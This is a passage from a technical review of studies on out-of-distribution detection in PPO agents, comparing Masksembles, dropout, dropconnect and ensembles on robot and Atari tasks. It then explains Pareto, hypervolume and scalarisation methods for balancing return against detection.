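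For the games, Bykovets and colleagues first tried corrupting the picture with noise, masks or blank frames. Uncertainty scores in Seaquest generally rose, but not reliably for blank frames and heavy noise. They decided that such pictures represent OOD states poorly, and instead used recordings of people playing levels that the agents had never reached. These are real game states, and at least some are beyond the agents' abilities, since the trained agents played very badly in the later mazes of Ms. Pac-Man.

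However, in these recordings both the level and the player are new. Even on a familiar level, a person moves to parts of the screen that the agent never visits, and the score display may differ too. Bykovets and colleagues count all of this as OOD because it lies away from the agent's own trajectories. But the results don't show whether the agent notices a new level, because the study didn't compare these recordings with ones of people playing the old levels.

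### Return and detection

The table gives each agent's average return, rounded to a whole number. The brackets contain the ROC-AUC of value uncertainty, then that of policy uncertainty. Plain PPO has no sub-models, so it has no disagreement score.

| Task | Plain PPO | Masksembles | Dropout | Dropconnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,190 | 4,885 (0.82, 0.84) | 2,471 (0.31, 0.43) | 1,611 (0.54, 0.47) | 989 (0.17, 0.53) |
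| HalfCheetah | 3,057 | 2,674 (0.76, 0.73) | 2,015 (0.40, 0.37) | 652 (0.74, 0.63) | 713 (0.74, 0.82) |
| Walker2d | 2,959 | 2,328 (0.76, 0.70) | 657 (0.40, 0.68) | 859 (0.65, 0.28) | 129 (0.97, 0.98) |
| Swimmer | 179 | 151 (0.88, 0.85) | 78 (0.87, 0.62) | 49 (0.62, 0.48) | 26 (0.93, 0.83) |
| Seaquest | 3,899 | 3,524 (0.82, 0.79) | 3,445 (0.81, 0.91) | 3,005 (0.67, 0.66) | 123 (0.51, 0.51) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,405 | 1,856 (0.73, 0.86) | 2,169 (0.93, 0.74) | 1,697 (0.77, 0.77) | 210 (0.59, 0.40) |
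| Berzerk | 584 | 648 (0.78, 0.77) | 562 (0.57, 0.63) | 638 (0.58, 0.68) | 260 (0.51, 0.46) |
| Space Invaders | 866 | 587 (0.58, 0.58) | 707 (0.58, 0.60) | 760 (0.58, 0.51) | 270 (0.49, 0.47) |

Masksembles did best overall. In Ant it kept 94% of the baseline's return and detected out-of-distribution (OOD) states fairly well, while dropout lost half the return and ranked OOD states as more familiar than ordinary ones. Masksembles averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.77 over the eight tasks with either score, and the other methods averaged between 0.56 and 0.64.

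Masksembles did worst on Space Invaders, where it lost about a third of the return and scored only 0.58 for out-of-distribution detection, not much better than guessing. None of the other methods scored above 0.60.

Agents with sub-models earned less than plain PPO in 30 of 32 cases. The exceptions were Masksembles and dropconnect in Berzerk. This supports the claim that adding a means of detection lowers return, although some of the gap may come from training settings that suited plain PPO. Masksembles earned between 6% and 32% less than plain PPO in seven of the eight tasks, so Bykovets and colleagues are generous when they write that it gives good detection "while matching the performance of original RL agents".

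Even the better ROC-AUCs are modest for an alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar states follow bell curves of equal width, and an engineer sets the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.84 catches about 18% of unfamiliar states, and one with 0.58 catches about 2%. An agent in trouble passes through many unfamiliar states, so it may eventually set off the alarm, but perhaps too late to help.

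The choice between policy uncertainty and value uncertainty as the detection score also matters, more for dropout than for Masksembles. With Masksembles, the two scores never differ by more than 0.13. With dropout, policy uncertainty gets 0.68 in Walker2d and value uncertainty gets 0.40, but in Ms. Pac-Man value uncertainty is better by 0.19. An engineer using dropout would need OOD examples from the task to know which score to use.

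### The methods do not lie on one curve

The methods with higher returns mostly did not have lower ROC-AUCs, as they would if better detection always meant a lower return. Comparing Masksembles with each of the other three methods in each of the eight tasks gives 24 comparisons. Masksembles had both the higher return and the higher ROC-AUC in 18 of them, and the count is the same whether one uses value or policy uncertainty.

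Some of the remaining comparisons look like a trade-off. In Seaquest, dropout had a slightly lower return than Masksembles, but its policy uncertainty detected OOD states better (0.91 against 0.79). In Space Invaders, however, dropout beat Masksembles on both return and policy-uncertainty ROC-AUC.

The Ant results show the expected pattern if we leave out Masksembles. From dropout to dropconnect to the ensemble, return falls from 2,471 to 1,611 to 989, while the ROC-AUC of policy uncertainty rises from 0.43 to 0.47 to 0.53. But all three ROC-AUC values are close to 0.5, the score for random guessing, and the ROC-AUC of value uncertainty doesn't follow the same order.

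Comparing tasks doesn't reveal a trade-off either, because dropout did better on both reward and detection in the games than on the robots. It kept 82% to 96% of the baseline's return in the games, against 22% to 66% on the robots, and its average ROC-AUC was 0.72 against 0.51. The comparison is loose because the unfamiliar states differ between the robots and the games.

These results therefore fit a weaker claim than "trade-off" suggests, namely that sub-models usually reduce PPO's return, by an amount that varies a lot with the method. A poor method can be worse at both earning return and detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Bykovets and colleagues next ran a two-objective search for the best agents each method can produce, because those agents are needed to tell whether a compromise is unavoidable.

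### A failed agent can look like a good detector

The Walker2d ensembles had the highest ROC-AUCs in the table, 0.97 and 0.98, but their return was only 4% of the baseline's. Bykovets and colleagues explain that the policy had collapsed, so its familiar states hardly varied. If a robot falls over in the same way every time, its 2,000 familiar states are nearly identical, and almost any change in its legs or in gravity stands out. Because the test was so easy, we can infer little from the high scores about how the same method would do with a robot that can walk.

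Policy collapse can also make detection scores misleadingly low. The Ant ensembles earned a fifth of the baseline's return, and their value uncertainty had a ROC-AUC of 0.17, so their critics' estimates differed more in ordinary states than in altered ones. Bykovets and colleagues warn that the ensembles' results may be invalid because the policies are so poor.

The problem also affects agents that have not collapsed. Each agent supplies its own familiar states, and each robot also generates its own unfamiliar ones, so the test differs somewhat from agent to agent. A skilled agent gets further into a game and sees a wider range of screens, some of which may resemble the advanced levels. That would make detection harder even if the network were as sensitive to novelty as before. A link between high return and weak detection could then arise from the test alone.

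Giving every agent the same familiar states would not solve this, because a state is defined as familiar only relative to a particular policy. Comparing agents with similar returns would help, as would reporting how varied each agent's familiar states are. Bykovets and colleagues did neither, so the ensembles' detection scores are best disregarded.

### Why the ensembles failed

Ensembles earned between 3% and 45% of the baseline's return, which is surprising given how well they do in image classification. In value-based reinforcement learning, too, *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) reported that detection was reliable with ensembles but unreliable with a form of dropout.

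Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's benchmark, which used two off-policy algorithms, favoured ensembles overall, but the results were mixed. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the best ROC-AUC was 0.993 for ensembles, 0.992 for dropconnect and 0.78 for dropout. On Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole and holds it upright, ensembles came last with 0.62, against 0.73 for the other two. These are each method's best results among many altered versions of the task, so they overstate how well all three methods typically performed. The main advantage of ensembles was that their results varied less between runs.

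Bykovets and colleagues blame the failure in PPO on the shared buffer. They also trained five networks separately, each with a quarter of the usual experience, and tested every group of four. Separate training improved the ensembles' return in three of the four tasks they reported:

| Task | Return, shared buffer | Return, separate training | ROC-AUC, separate training (value, policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
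| Walker2d | 129 | 436 | 0.34, 0.64 |
| Swimmer | 26 | 0.4 | 0.26, 0.39 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 210 | 1,089 | 0.16, 0.67 |
| Space Invaders | 270 | 402 | 0.33, 0.36 |

In Swimmer, as described earlier, averaging the outputs of decent but different policies produced useless movement. Value uncertainty was worse than guessing at detecting out-of-distribution states in all four tasks. Each critic estimates the return of its own network's policy, so critics trained separately can disagree strongly even in ordinary states. Training the networks separately therefore recovered some return but ruined value uncertainty as a detector.

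There is a third way to train an ensemble with PPO, and it works much better for return. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Applicable Reinforcement Learning*, had four sub-policies act together. The agent draws each action from the average of their probabilities,

π̂(a|s) = ¼ · (π₁(a|s) + π₂(a|s) + π₃(a|s) + π₄(a|s))

and all four learn from the resulting data. The ratio for sub-policy k is then πₖ(a|s) / π̂(a|s). When the data are new, the four ratios for any action average exactly 1, and none can exceed 4. With the shared buffer, by contrast, one sub-model acts alone. If it takes an action to which it gives a probability of 0.02, and another sub-model gives that action 0.60, the ratio is 30.

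Their method, Ensemble PPO, also trains the average policy directly and penalises overlap between the sub-policies. The overlap of two sub-policies in a state is

Σ πᵢ(a|s) · πⱼ(a|s)

summed over all actions. It is 1 if both always choose the same action and 0 if they never do. After 10 million steps of training, the average scores over five runs were as follows.

| Game | Plain PPO | Four policies trained separately, then averaged | Ensemble PPO without overlap penalty | Ensemble PPO |
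|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,175 | 815 | 1,173 | 1,984 |
| Amidar | 284 | 114 | 305 | 440 |
| Pong | 20.8 | 7.6 | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,110 | 563 | 1,581 | 1,881 |

Without the penalty, four policies that learned from common data roughly matched plain PPO in three games and beat it in Seaquest. Adding the penalty, which pushes the policies apart, raised the score in all four games. This is evidence against the view that diversity among sub-models must reduce return in on-policy training. But the penalty pushed the policies apart only slightly. In a stock-trading task, two sub-policies preferred different actions in 15.9% of cases with the penalty, compared with 14.3% without it. The experiments also did not include OOD detection, so nobody knows whether sub-policies trained this way disagree more in unfamiliar states. They do suggest that the collapse of the ensembles in Bykovets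 and colleagues' study came at least partly from how the networks shared data, rather than from the use of ensembles itself.

### Dropout's losses on the robots

Something similar is probably true of dropout. Bykovets and colleagues' dropout agents kept 66% of the baseline's return in HalfCheetah and 22% in Walker2d. These agents used a new mask for every prediction, which created the mismatch that Hausknecht and Wagener removed by saving each mask.

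Hausknecht and Wagener also found that ordinary dropout lowered PPO's performance by 21% on average in Stable-Baselines3, the library Bykovets and colleagues wrote their code for. Some of the loss in return that dropout caused on the robots was therefore probably avoidable. Saved masks might also have raised or lowered dropout's detection scores.

### More sub-models and more dropout

Comparing agents that use the same method is a better test of the trade-off, because fewer other things differ. Bykovets and colleagues made these comparisons among the agents trained in their two-objective search. Masksembles and ensembles with more sub-models detected OOD states clearly better, while their return stayed level or fell slightly. Agents with more dropout had lower return and were not noticeably better at detection.

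The sub-model result is the closest the study comes to a trade-off within a single method, and it fits the argument about shared data. With eight sub-models instead of four, each would produce an eighth of the data it learns from instead of a quarter. Bykovets and colleagues add that more masks in a layer of fixed size leave fewer units for each sub-model, which could also lower return.

However, detection may have improved for a simpler reason than greater diversity. The score is a standard deviation, which is noisy when calculated from only a few values. If the sub-models' outputs were independent draws from a bell curve, the score's typical error would be about 42% with four sub-models and 27% with eight. Adding sub-models would then make the score less noisy even if the sub-models were no more diverse than before.

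In the search, raising the dropout rate lowered return and improved detection little or not at all, so an engineer using dropout would choose a low rate. This agrees with Durasov and colleagues' explanation of why dropout's outputs are too similar.

These are averages over agents that also differed in learning rate, network size and other settings, so the comparisons are not controlled. In the search, Bykovets and colleagues created the OOD states by adding random noise to the observations, which makes them easier to recognise than states with altered physics.

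### Other scores and other algorithms

Bykovets and colleagues also tried two scores that do not depend on disagreement: the entropy of the sub-models' average action probabilities, and 1 minus the highest of those probabilities. The ROC-AUCs of the best method in each game ranged from 0.45 to 0.53, too close to chance (0.5) for either score to be a reliable detector. Sedlmeier and colleagues got somewhat better results with entropy in CoinRun, though still not good enough for reliable detection. They kept only the most successful agents and used a single network for each, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

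Measuring disagreement by the largest difference between any two sub-models' action outputs, instead of by the standard deviation, changed the results little, so the advantage of Masksembles does not seem to depend on the exact formula.

In HalfCheetah, Bykovets and colleagues repeated the search with two other on-policy algorithms. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, limits each update to keep the new policy close to the old one. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is simpler and has no such limit. All the methods with sub-models tended to do worse than the baseline. Masksembles still gave the best results, but its results varied widely and it had no clear advantage in detection. With A2C, it produced both the best agent and some of the worst, and high learning rates could make training fail completely.

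Bykovets and colleagues suspect that the limits on policy change in PPO and TRPO protect each sub-model from some of the harm done by the others' data. They read the results as confirming the general trend. The results do support it for the loss of return, but they come from only one robot and show no clear difference in detection, so they provide little evidence about whether the two measures conflict.

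### Noise and unequal conditions

The results tables have no error bars, and three seeds are few for reinforcement learning. The Space Invaders returns give some idea of the noise. Masksembles earned 587 when its sub-models voted, 32% below the baseline, but 774 when one randomly chosen sub-model acted alone, 11% below. Dropout showed the opposite pattern, earning 707 with voting and 583 with a single sub-model. There is no obvious reason why voting should hurt one method and help the other this much, so chance is a likely explanation. In Ant, a single Masksembles sub-model earned 5,746, more than plain PPO.

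Differences of 10% or 20% in return are therefore weak evidence, and the gap between Masksembles and the baseline is this large in several tasks. The drop in the ensembles' return is far too large to be noise.

The networks also differed in size in HalfCheetah, where Masksembles had 384 units per layer and the other methods had 256. Bykovets and colleagues say that the others did not benefit from more units. A larger layer can also be a fair way to make up for the units that each mask switches off. At a scale of 1.5, for instance, each sub-model in a 384-unit layer would have about 256 units. But the difference made Masksembles less of a drop-in replacement in HalfCheetah than in Ant, where all the methods used 64 units. In Walker2d, the researchers used a layer size of 128 for every method because it slightly helped Masksembles and dropout.

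Bykovets and colleagues also give conflicting descriptions of their experiments, which is a problem for anyone trying to repeat them. In one place they describe 50 altered versions of each robot's world with 100 steps in each, and in another, five versions with up to 500 steps. With only five, the ROC-AUC could depend heavily on which changes happened to be included. They list a training budget of 1 million steps for the Atari games, but give the separately trained networks 3 or 4 million steps each and call this a quarter of the baseline's budget.

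A limited search found no independent replication. Some later research on on-policy agents uses uncertainty to help the agent learn rather than to warn an operator. In *Overcoming Non-Stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*, for example, the critic's uncertainty guides exploration when the environment keeps changing.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the claim that detection gets worse as an agent's return rises. Bykovets and colleagues compared different agents after training but did not track any single agent during training. Sedlmeier and colleagues tracked entropy during training, but their result may not apply to disagreement between sub-models.

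## How are reward and detection set up as a Pareto problem?

One agent can have a higher return than another and still be worse at detection, so comparing them takes a rule for two measures at once. Bykovets and colleagues treat the training settings as the unknown and look for the settings that give the best pairs of results. Let θ stand for everything an engineer chooses before training, such as the uncertainty method, the number of sub-models and the learning rate. J(θ) is the expected return of the resulting agent, and D(θ) is the ROC-AUC of its uncertainty score. The problem is then

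maximise over θ: (J(θ), D(θ))

A pair of numbers has no single maximum unless one agent leads on both. Pareto optimisation therefore looks for every agent that no other agent beats outright. Settings θ dominate settings θ′ if

J(θ) ≥ J(θ′) and D(θ) ≥ D(θ′), and at least one of the two is strictly greater.

The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto set, and their pairs (J, D) form the Pareto front. On these two measures, there is never a reason to prefer a dominated agent. Choosing between two agents on the front depends on how much return better detection is worth, which the front itself does not determine.

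A common way to measure the quality of a whole front is its hypervolume. The engineer picks a reference point r = (r₁, r₂) at the bottom of the acceptable range and draws a rectangle from r to each agent's pair p = (p₁, p₂). The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together:

HV(P; r) = area of ⋃ₚ [r₁, p₁] × [r₂, p₂]

Overlapping parts count once, so a dominated agent adds nothing. With three objectives the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

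### A worked example

The HalfCheetah results for policy uncertainty show how this works. Plain PPO has no detector, so it counts as 0.5.

| Agent | Return | Return ÷ baseline | ROC-AUC | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,056.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | – |
| Masksembles | 2,673.6 | 0.87 | 0.73 | – |
| Dropout | 2,014.6 | 0.66 | 0.37 | Plain PPO, Masksembles |
| Dropconnect | 651.8 | 0.21 | 0.63 | Masksembles, ensemble |
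| Ensemble | 713.4 | 0.23 | 0.82 | – |

The front has three points: plain PPO, Masksembles and the ensemble. To choose one of them, an engineer could turn the two objectives into one number, which is known as scalarisation. The simplest version is a weighted sum,

w · (return ÷ baseline) + (1 − w) · ROC-AUC

where w is the weight on reward. With w = 0.5, Masksembles gets 0.80, plain PPO 0.75 and the ensemble 0.53. The ensemble wins only if w is below about 0.12, and plain PPO wins only if w is above about 0.65. Masksembles wins everywhere in between.

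If the returns were not divided by the baseline's return, plain PPO would score highest at any reward weight above about 0.0006, because raw returns are in the thousands while ROC-AUCs stay below 1.

From the reference point (0, 0.5), the Masksembles rectangle has an area of 0.875 × 0.23 ≈ 0.20. The ensemble adds a strip of 0.233 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02, for a hypervolume of about 0.22. Plain PPO adds nothing because its rectangle has no height. If the reference point were (0, 0), plain PPO would contribute and the hypervolume would be 0.72. Two hypervolumes are therefore comparable only if they share a reference point and units.

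The ensemble's place on the Pareto front is doubtful. Its policy is poor, and with value uncertainty it scores 0.74, while Masksembles scores 0.76. Masksembles then dominates it, leaving only two points on the front.

### Why ROC-AUC does not fit into the reward

It would be convenient to add detection to the reward and let PPO do the rest. But a reward belongs to a single step, whereas ROC-AUC compares two sets of states. For m OOD states x and n familiar states y, with an uncertainty score u,

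D = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [u(xᵢ) > u(yⱼ)]

where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the storeroom robot's score is 0.3 at some moment. Whether that is good or bad depends on its scores in all the other states, so there is no sensible number to pay out for that step.

Subtracting the uncertainty u(s) from the reward at each step would teach the robot to stay in states where its sub-models already agree. Its familiar states would then be more alike, which could raise the ROC-AUC, as in the collapsed Walker2d ensembles, without making the networks any more sensitive to unfamiliar states.

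Training also contains no OOD states unless someone supplies substitutes, such as noisy observations. Optimising D on these substitutes makes the agent better at detecting them, but the improvement may not carry over to the OOD states it meets later.

An engineer can bring in the second objective at four different places.

| Place | What changes | Use for OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search over training settings | Which agents the engineer trains and keeps | PPO agents |
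| Vector-valued reward | What the agent receives at each step | Related aims |
| Constraint | Which solutions are allowed | Image classifiers |
| Combination of gradients | The direction of each network update | Related aims |

The last column reflects a limited search, which found no agent trained with the lower three to detect its own unfamiliar states.

### Searching over training settings

The outer search leaves the learning algorithm alone:

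1. Choose training settings θ.
2. Train an agent with ordinary PPO, which still maximises only the return.
3. Measure its return in normal episodes, and its ROC-AUC on its own familiar states and a set of substitute OOD states.
4. Record the pair and update the list of undominated agents.
5. Choose new settings and repeat until the computing budget runs out.

Bykovets and colleagues did this with Optuna, an automatic tuning program, and tried 190 settings for each method on each robot. For the four methods with sub-models, that makes 760 complete training runs per robot. They created the substitute OOD states with uniform noise whose magnitude was twice each reading's standard deviation.

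This approach can use ROC-AUC directly because the search doesn't need gradients. However, every run still trains for return alone, so the search can only select from the agents that this training produces.

The choice of new settings in step 5 can be random, or it can use what earlier runs revealed. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, took the second route for a related pair of aims, performance and robustness. They tuned a controller with four adjustable numbers that keeps a rod upright on a rotating arm. After each trial, a statistical model (a Gaussian process) predicts the results of untested controllers, along with how uncertain each prediction is. The program then tries the controller with the largest expected gain in hypervolume:

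EHI(θ) = E[ HV(P ∪ {f(θ)}; r) − HV(P; r) ]

Here P is the current front and f(θ) is the unknown pair of results. In the HalfCheetah example, suppose the model assigns equal probability to two results for some new settings, (0.95, 0.75) and (0.70, 0.60). The first would raise the hypervolume from 0.222 to 0.254. The second would add nothing, because Masksembles dominates it. The expected gain is therefore about 0.016, which the program compares with the expected gain for other settings.

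The objectives need comparable scales here too. Returns in the pendulum task ranged from −500 to 0, but every controller that kept the rod up scored above −20. A linear scale would have squeezed all of these controllers into the top 4%, so Turchetta and colleagues stretched that part to fill the upper half.

Five controllers per method were trained in simulation, and each was tested five times on a real pendulum in each of four conditions. Controllers tuned for performance alone dropped the rod in 80% to 100% of tests. Adding tolerance of delayed sensor readings as a second objective cut this to between 20% and 84%. When the second objective was tolerance of weakened motor commands instead, the rod never fell. The choice of second objective therefore mattered about as much as having one.

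Some controllers looked stable during the search but failed in longer simulations. This can happen whenever a search keeps the best of many noisy measurements, because some candidates score well by luck. The agents on a front therefore need a second measurement, with new episodes and preferably a different kind of OOD state. Robustness also differs from detection, because a robust controller keeps the rod up in changed conditions but doesn't warn anyone about the change.

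### A reward with several parts

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the environment returns a list of rewards at each step, say one for speed and one for saving energy. Each objective then has its own return,

Gᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ · rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)

The most direct algorithm fixes a set of weights, trains a policy on the weighted sum of the rewards, and starts again with other weights. Finally, it deletes the dominated policies. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues call this an outer-loop method in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* and contrast it with inner-loop methods, which learn several policies in parallel.

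Detection would have to become something the agent does at each step. The robot could have an extra action, "raise the alarm", with a second reward of +1 for an alarm in an unfamiliar state and −1 for a false alarm. This can work if training includes episodes labelled as unfamiliar, but it trains a yes-or-no decision rather than the ranking of states that ROC-AUC measures.

If the engineer combines the two returns with anything other than a weighted sum, the ranking of policies can depend on whether the returns are averaged over episodes before or after they are combined. Suppose a policy is scored by the lower of its two returns. Policy A ends half its episodes with returns of (1, 0) and the other half with (0, 1), while policy B always gets (0.4, 0.4). If the engineer averages each return first and then takes the lower average, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4. If the engineer takes the lower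 return in each episode and then averages, A scores 0 and B still scores 0.4, so B ranks higher.

Chouaki and colleagues recommend the second order when the result of each single run matters, as with a rescue robot. A robot that is fast on some days and careful on others would do well under the first order, but that doesn't help if something goes wrong on a day when it is fast. Under the second order, the best action can also depend on the returns the agent has already accumulated, so their algorithm gives the policy those returns as an additional input.

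Dominance can also enter the training signal itself. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, train language models that call tools such as search engines, with one reward for correct answers and another for few tool calls. The model makes several attempts at each question. Attempts that no other attempt dominates get rank 1, those that only rank-1 attempts dominate get rank 2, and so on. With N ranks, an attempt of rank ρ has the advantage

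A = N − ρ + 1 + β · (q − ½)

where q is its weighted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its rank, and β is at most 1. The weights can therefore reorder attempts within a rank, but can never lift an attempt above one from a better rank. This reduces the influence of arbitrary weights, though it still requires a score for every attempt on both objectives.

### A minimum standard for detection

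An engineer who knows how good the alarm has to be can make detection a constraint:

maximise J(θ) subject to D(θ) ≥ d

In the HalfCheetah example, a detection floor of 0.7 selects Masksembles, a floor of 0.8 selects the ensemble, and no agent meets a floor of 0.9. A floor is often easier to discuss with an operator than a weight, because a required detection rate means something outside the calculation.

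A standard way to solve such problems puts a price λ on falling short of the floor. The program alternates between two steps:

1. Change the network to increase J + λ · (D − d).
2. Replace λ by max(0, λ − η · (D − d)), where η is a small step size.

The Lagrange multiplier rises while detection is below the floor and falls once detection exceeds it. Both steps assume that D has a usable gradient, which ROC-AUC lacks because it changes in jumps.

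Researchers working on image classifiers have made OOD detection the objective and task performance a constraint, rather than the reverse. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) minimises the share of OOD images that the detector misses, subject to a limit α on false alarms and a limit τ on classification error. Because nobody has a representative sample of future OOD images, the method uses unlabelled "wild" images that a deployed classifier receives, some familiar and some not.

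It may seem odd that unlabelled images can teach a detector anything. Suppose 10% of the wild images are OOD and the false-alarm limit is 5%. The share of wild images that the detector accepts as familiar is then at least

0.1 · (miss rate) + 0.9 · 0.95

The second term is fixed once false alarms reach the limit. The only way to lower the total further is to miss fewer OOD images, so the program can minimise the total, which it can measure without knowing which images are OOD.

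Counts of misses also change in jumps, so *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), like the original method, replaces them with a smooth curve. For m wild images x with detector scores E(x), the quantity to minimise is

(1/m) · Σᵢ 1 / (1 + exp(w · E(xᵢ)))

where w is a learned number that here sets the steepness of the curve. An image with a very high score adds almost 0 and one with a very low score almost 1. The same trick would give ROC-AUC a gradient.

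*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on plant photographs, describes unlabelled wild data as the most realistic assumption of any method it covers. Its own wild set was less realistic, because it combined unlabelled plant photographs with images from a ready-made OOD collection. A robot's deployment logs could serve as wild data. But those logs come from one particular policy, and an on-policy agent's familiar states change with every update, so the program would be applying the false-alarm limit to a shifting set of states.

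*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines several rewards with a constraint that every policy the agent tries during learning must satisfy. This is sensible for physical safety, but a minimum level of detection performance could hardly be enforced this way, because an untrained network has no useful detector.

### Combining two gradients

The fourth place is the weight update. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's weights improves an objective fastest. Let g₁ be the gradient of the return and g₂ the gradient of a smooth stand-in for ROC-AUC. If g₁ and g₂ point in partly opposite directions, updating the weights along their sum can improve one objective and worsen the other.

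Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, avoid this by using the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the two gradients:

choose α between 0 and 1 to minimise ‖α · g₁ + (1 − α) · g₂‖²

For two objectives the answer is

α = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

cut off at 0 and 1. Take a toy network with two weights, g₁ = (3, −1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (2, 0). A small step in that direction raises the return in proportion to (2, 0) · (3, −1) = 6, but changes detection in proportion to (2, 0) · (−1, 1) = −2, so detection gets worse. The formula gives α = 0.3 and the direction (0.2, 0.4), which improves both objectives at the same rate of 0.2.

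The algorithm repeatedly estimates both gradients from new data, calculates α, and uses it to weight the gradients when updating the network. If the shortest vector has length zero, no small step improves both objectives, and the network's parameters have reached a candidate point for the Pareto front. A single run ends at one such point, and the engineer has little control over which one. Hu and Luo therefore train a population of policies that approach the front from different directions. They tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks whose objectives were built into the reward and did not include OOD detection.

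The closest work to detection that combines gradients trains classifiers to stay accurate when the data change. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) first train for ordinary accuracy, then adjust the weights on the objectives at every step so that two penalties for relying on misleading cues also fall. Their method averaged 76.5% accuracy on two versions of a coloured-digit test, compared with 73.7% for a fixed weighted sum of the same objectives and 45.2% for ordinary training. These results measure generalisation rather than detection, because the classifier labels every input and has no option to flag one as out-of-distribution.

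Their analysis also shows a risk of using substitute objectives. In one example, the usual simplified penalty removed the solution they wanted from the Pareto front. Because that solution was dominated on the measured objectives, no choice of weights or optimiser could have found it. The same could happen to an agent that recognises altered physics well but random noise poorly, if detecting noise is the only substitute objective in the search.

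### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

The weighted sum selected all three points on the HalfCheetah front, but a weighted sum can miss points on a front. In the policy-uncertainty results for Seaquest, the front consists of plain PPO at (1.00, 0.50), Masksembles at (0.904, 0.79) and dropout at (0.884, 0.91). No weighted sum selects Masksembles, even though no other agent dominates it.

All points with the same weighted sum of return and ROC-AUC lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum means moving this line outwards until it touches the last point. Whatever the line's slope, that point is plain PPO or dropout, never Masksembles, because Masksembles lies below the straight line joining the other two. Masksembles has a return of 0.904 and a ROC-AUC of 0.79, while the joining line has a ROC-AUC of 0.84 at the same return. With a reward weight of 0.78, plain PPO and dropout tie at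 about 0.89 and Masksembles gets 0.88.

Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) measures shortfalls instead. It starts from an ideal point z that combines the best value of each objective, here (1.00, 0.91), and selects the agent with the smallest value of

max( w · (z₁ − return), (1 − w) · (z₂ − ROC-AUC) )

With w = 0.6, the result is 0.058 for Masksembles, 0.070 for dropout and 0.164 for plain PPO. Masksembles wins with the lowest value, as it does for any reward weight between about 0.51 and 0.81. Points with equal scores now lie on a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, so this method can select a point in a dent. A constraint can do the same. For example, requiring a detection score of at least 0.75 would also select Masksembles. With three seeds per agent, the dent itself may be noise, so this example illustrates the geometry and is not a finding about Seaquest.

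The Chebyshev formula is harder to train with because only the larger shortfall counts at each update, so training can switch abruptly from one objective to the other. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report that fixed versions often make deep reinforcement learning unstable. They instead use a smoothed maximum, which they sharpen when the objectives agree and soften when their gradients conflict. The ideal point is also hard to set, because nobody knows the best possible return in advance. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) uses a moving estimate of this point and reports that a smoothed Chebyshev formula was the most robust option on strongly dented fronts.

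A method that can reach every point on the front in principle may still miss some in practice. In an experiment from *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), Chebyshev scalarisation with 11 sets of weights found several solutions that weighted sums missed, but not the whole front. An algorithm that stores sets of undominated values directly found all but one of the solutions, and settled after 60,000 steps instead of 150,000.

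If both objectives are expected returns and the policy may act at random, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy. The front then never curves inward, because an agent can choose randomly between two policies before each episode, which puts its expected returns on the straight line between theirs. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows the same shape for long-run average costs, with non-random policies at the corners and mixtures in between.

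ROC-AUC is not an expected return, and tossing a coin does not average it. Suppose agents A and B each have a ROC-AUC of 0.8, but all of A's scores are higher than all of B's. In a quarter of comparisons, an OOD state scored by A meets a familiar state scored by B, and the OOD state always wins. In another quarter, the roles are reversed and it always loses. The mixture gets

¼ · (0.8 + 0.8 + 1 + 0) = 0.65

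Converting each agent's scores to percentiles of its own scores on familiar inputs solves this and brings the mixture back to 0.8. With this correction, randomly choosing dropout for 83% of episodes and plain PPO for 17% would match the return of Masksembles in Seaquest, with a ROC-AUC of 0.84. But the plain PPO episodes would run with no working detector. An operator with a single robot to protect would probably prefer Masksembles, the agent in the dent.

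The Pareto setup matters only if the objectives conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) applies Chebyshev subproblems to the software that connects a language model to its tools. On one benchmark, the Pareto front contained two candidates early in the search, but by the end a single candidate was best on both objectives, so any reasonable set of weights would have led to the same choice.

### From fixed weights to 21 subproblems

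Software in a large company's security centre raises more alerts than the analysts can read. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, trained a PPO agent to decide which alerts to pass on. Its reward had fixed weights of 0.6 for detecting threats, 0.2 for avoiding wasted reviews and 0.2 for limiting workload. The agent therefore learned only one compromise between these goals, and a centre with different priorities would have had to train another agent.

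Ghifiardi and Rachman then replaced the single set of weights with 21 sets, covering every way to divide a total of 1 among three objectives in steps of 0.2. Each set defines a subproblem with its own Chebyshev formula and policy. Over five random seeds, an average of 13 policies were undominated. About 12 of these also met the study's strict limit that at most 10% of the selected material be harmless.

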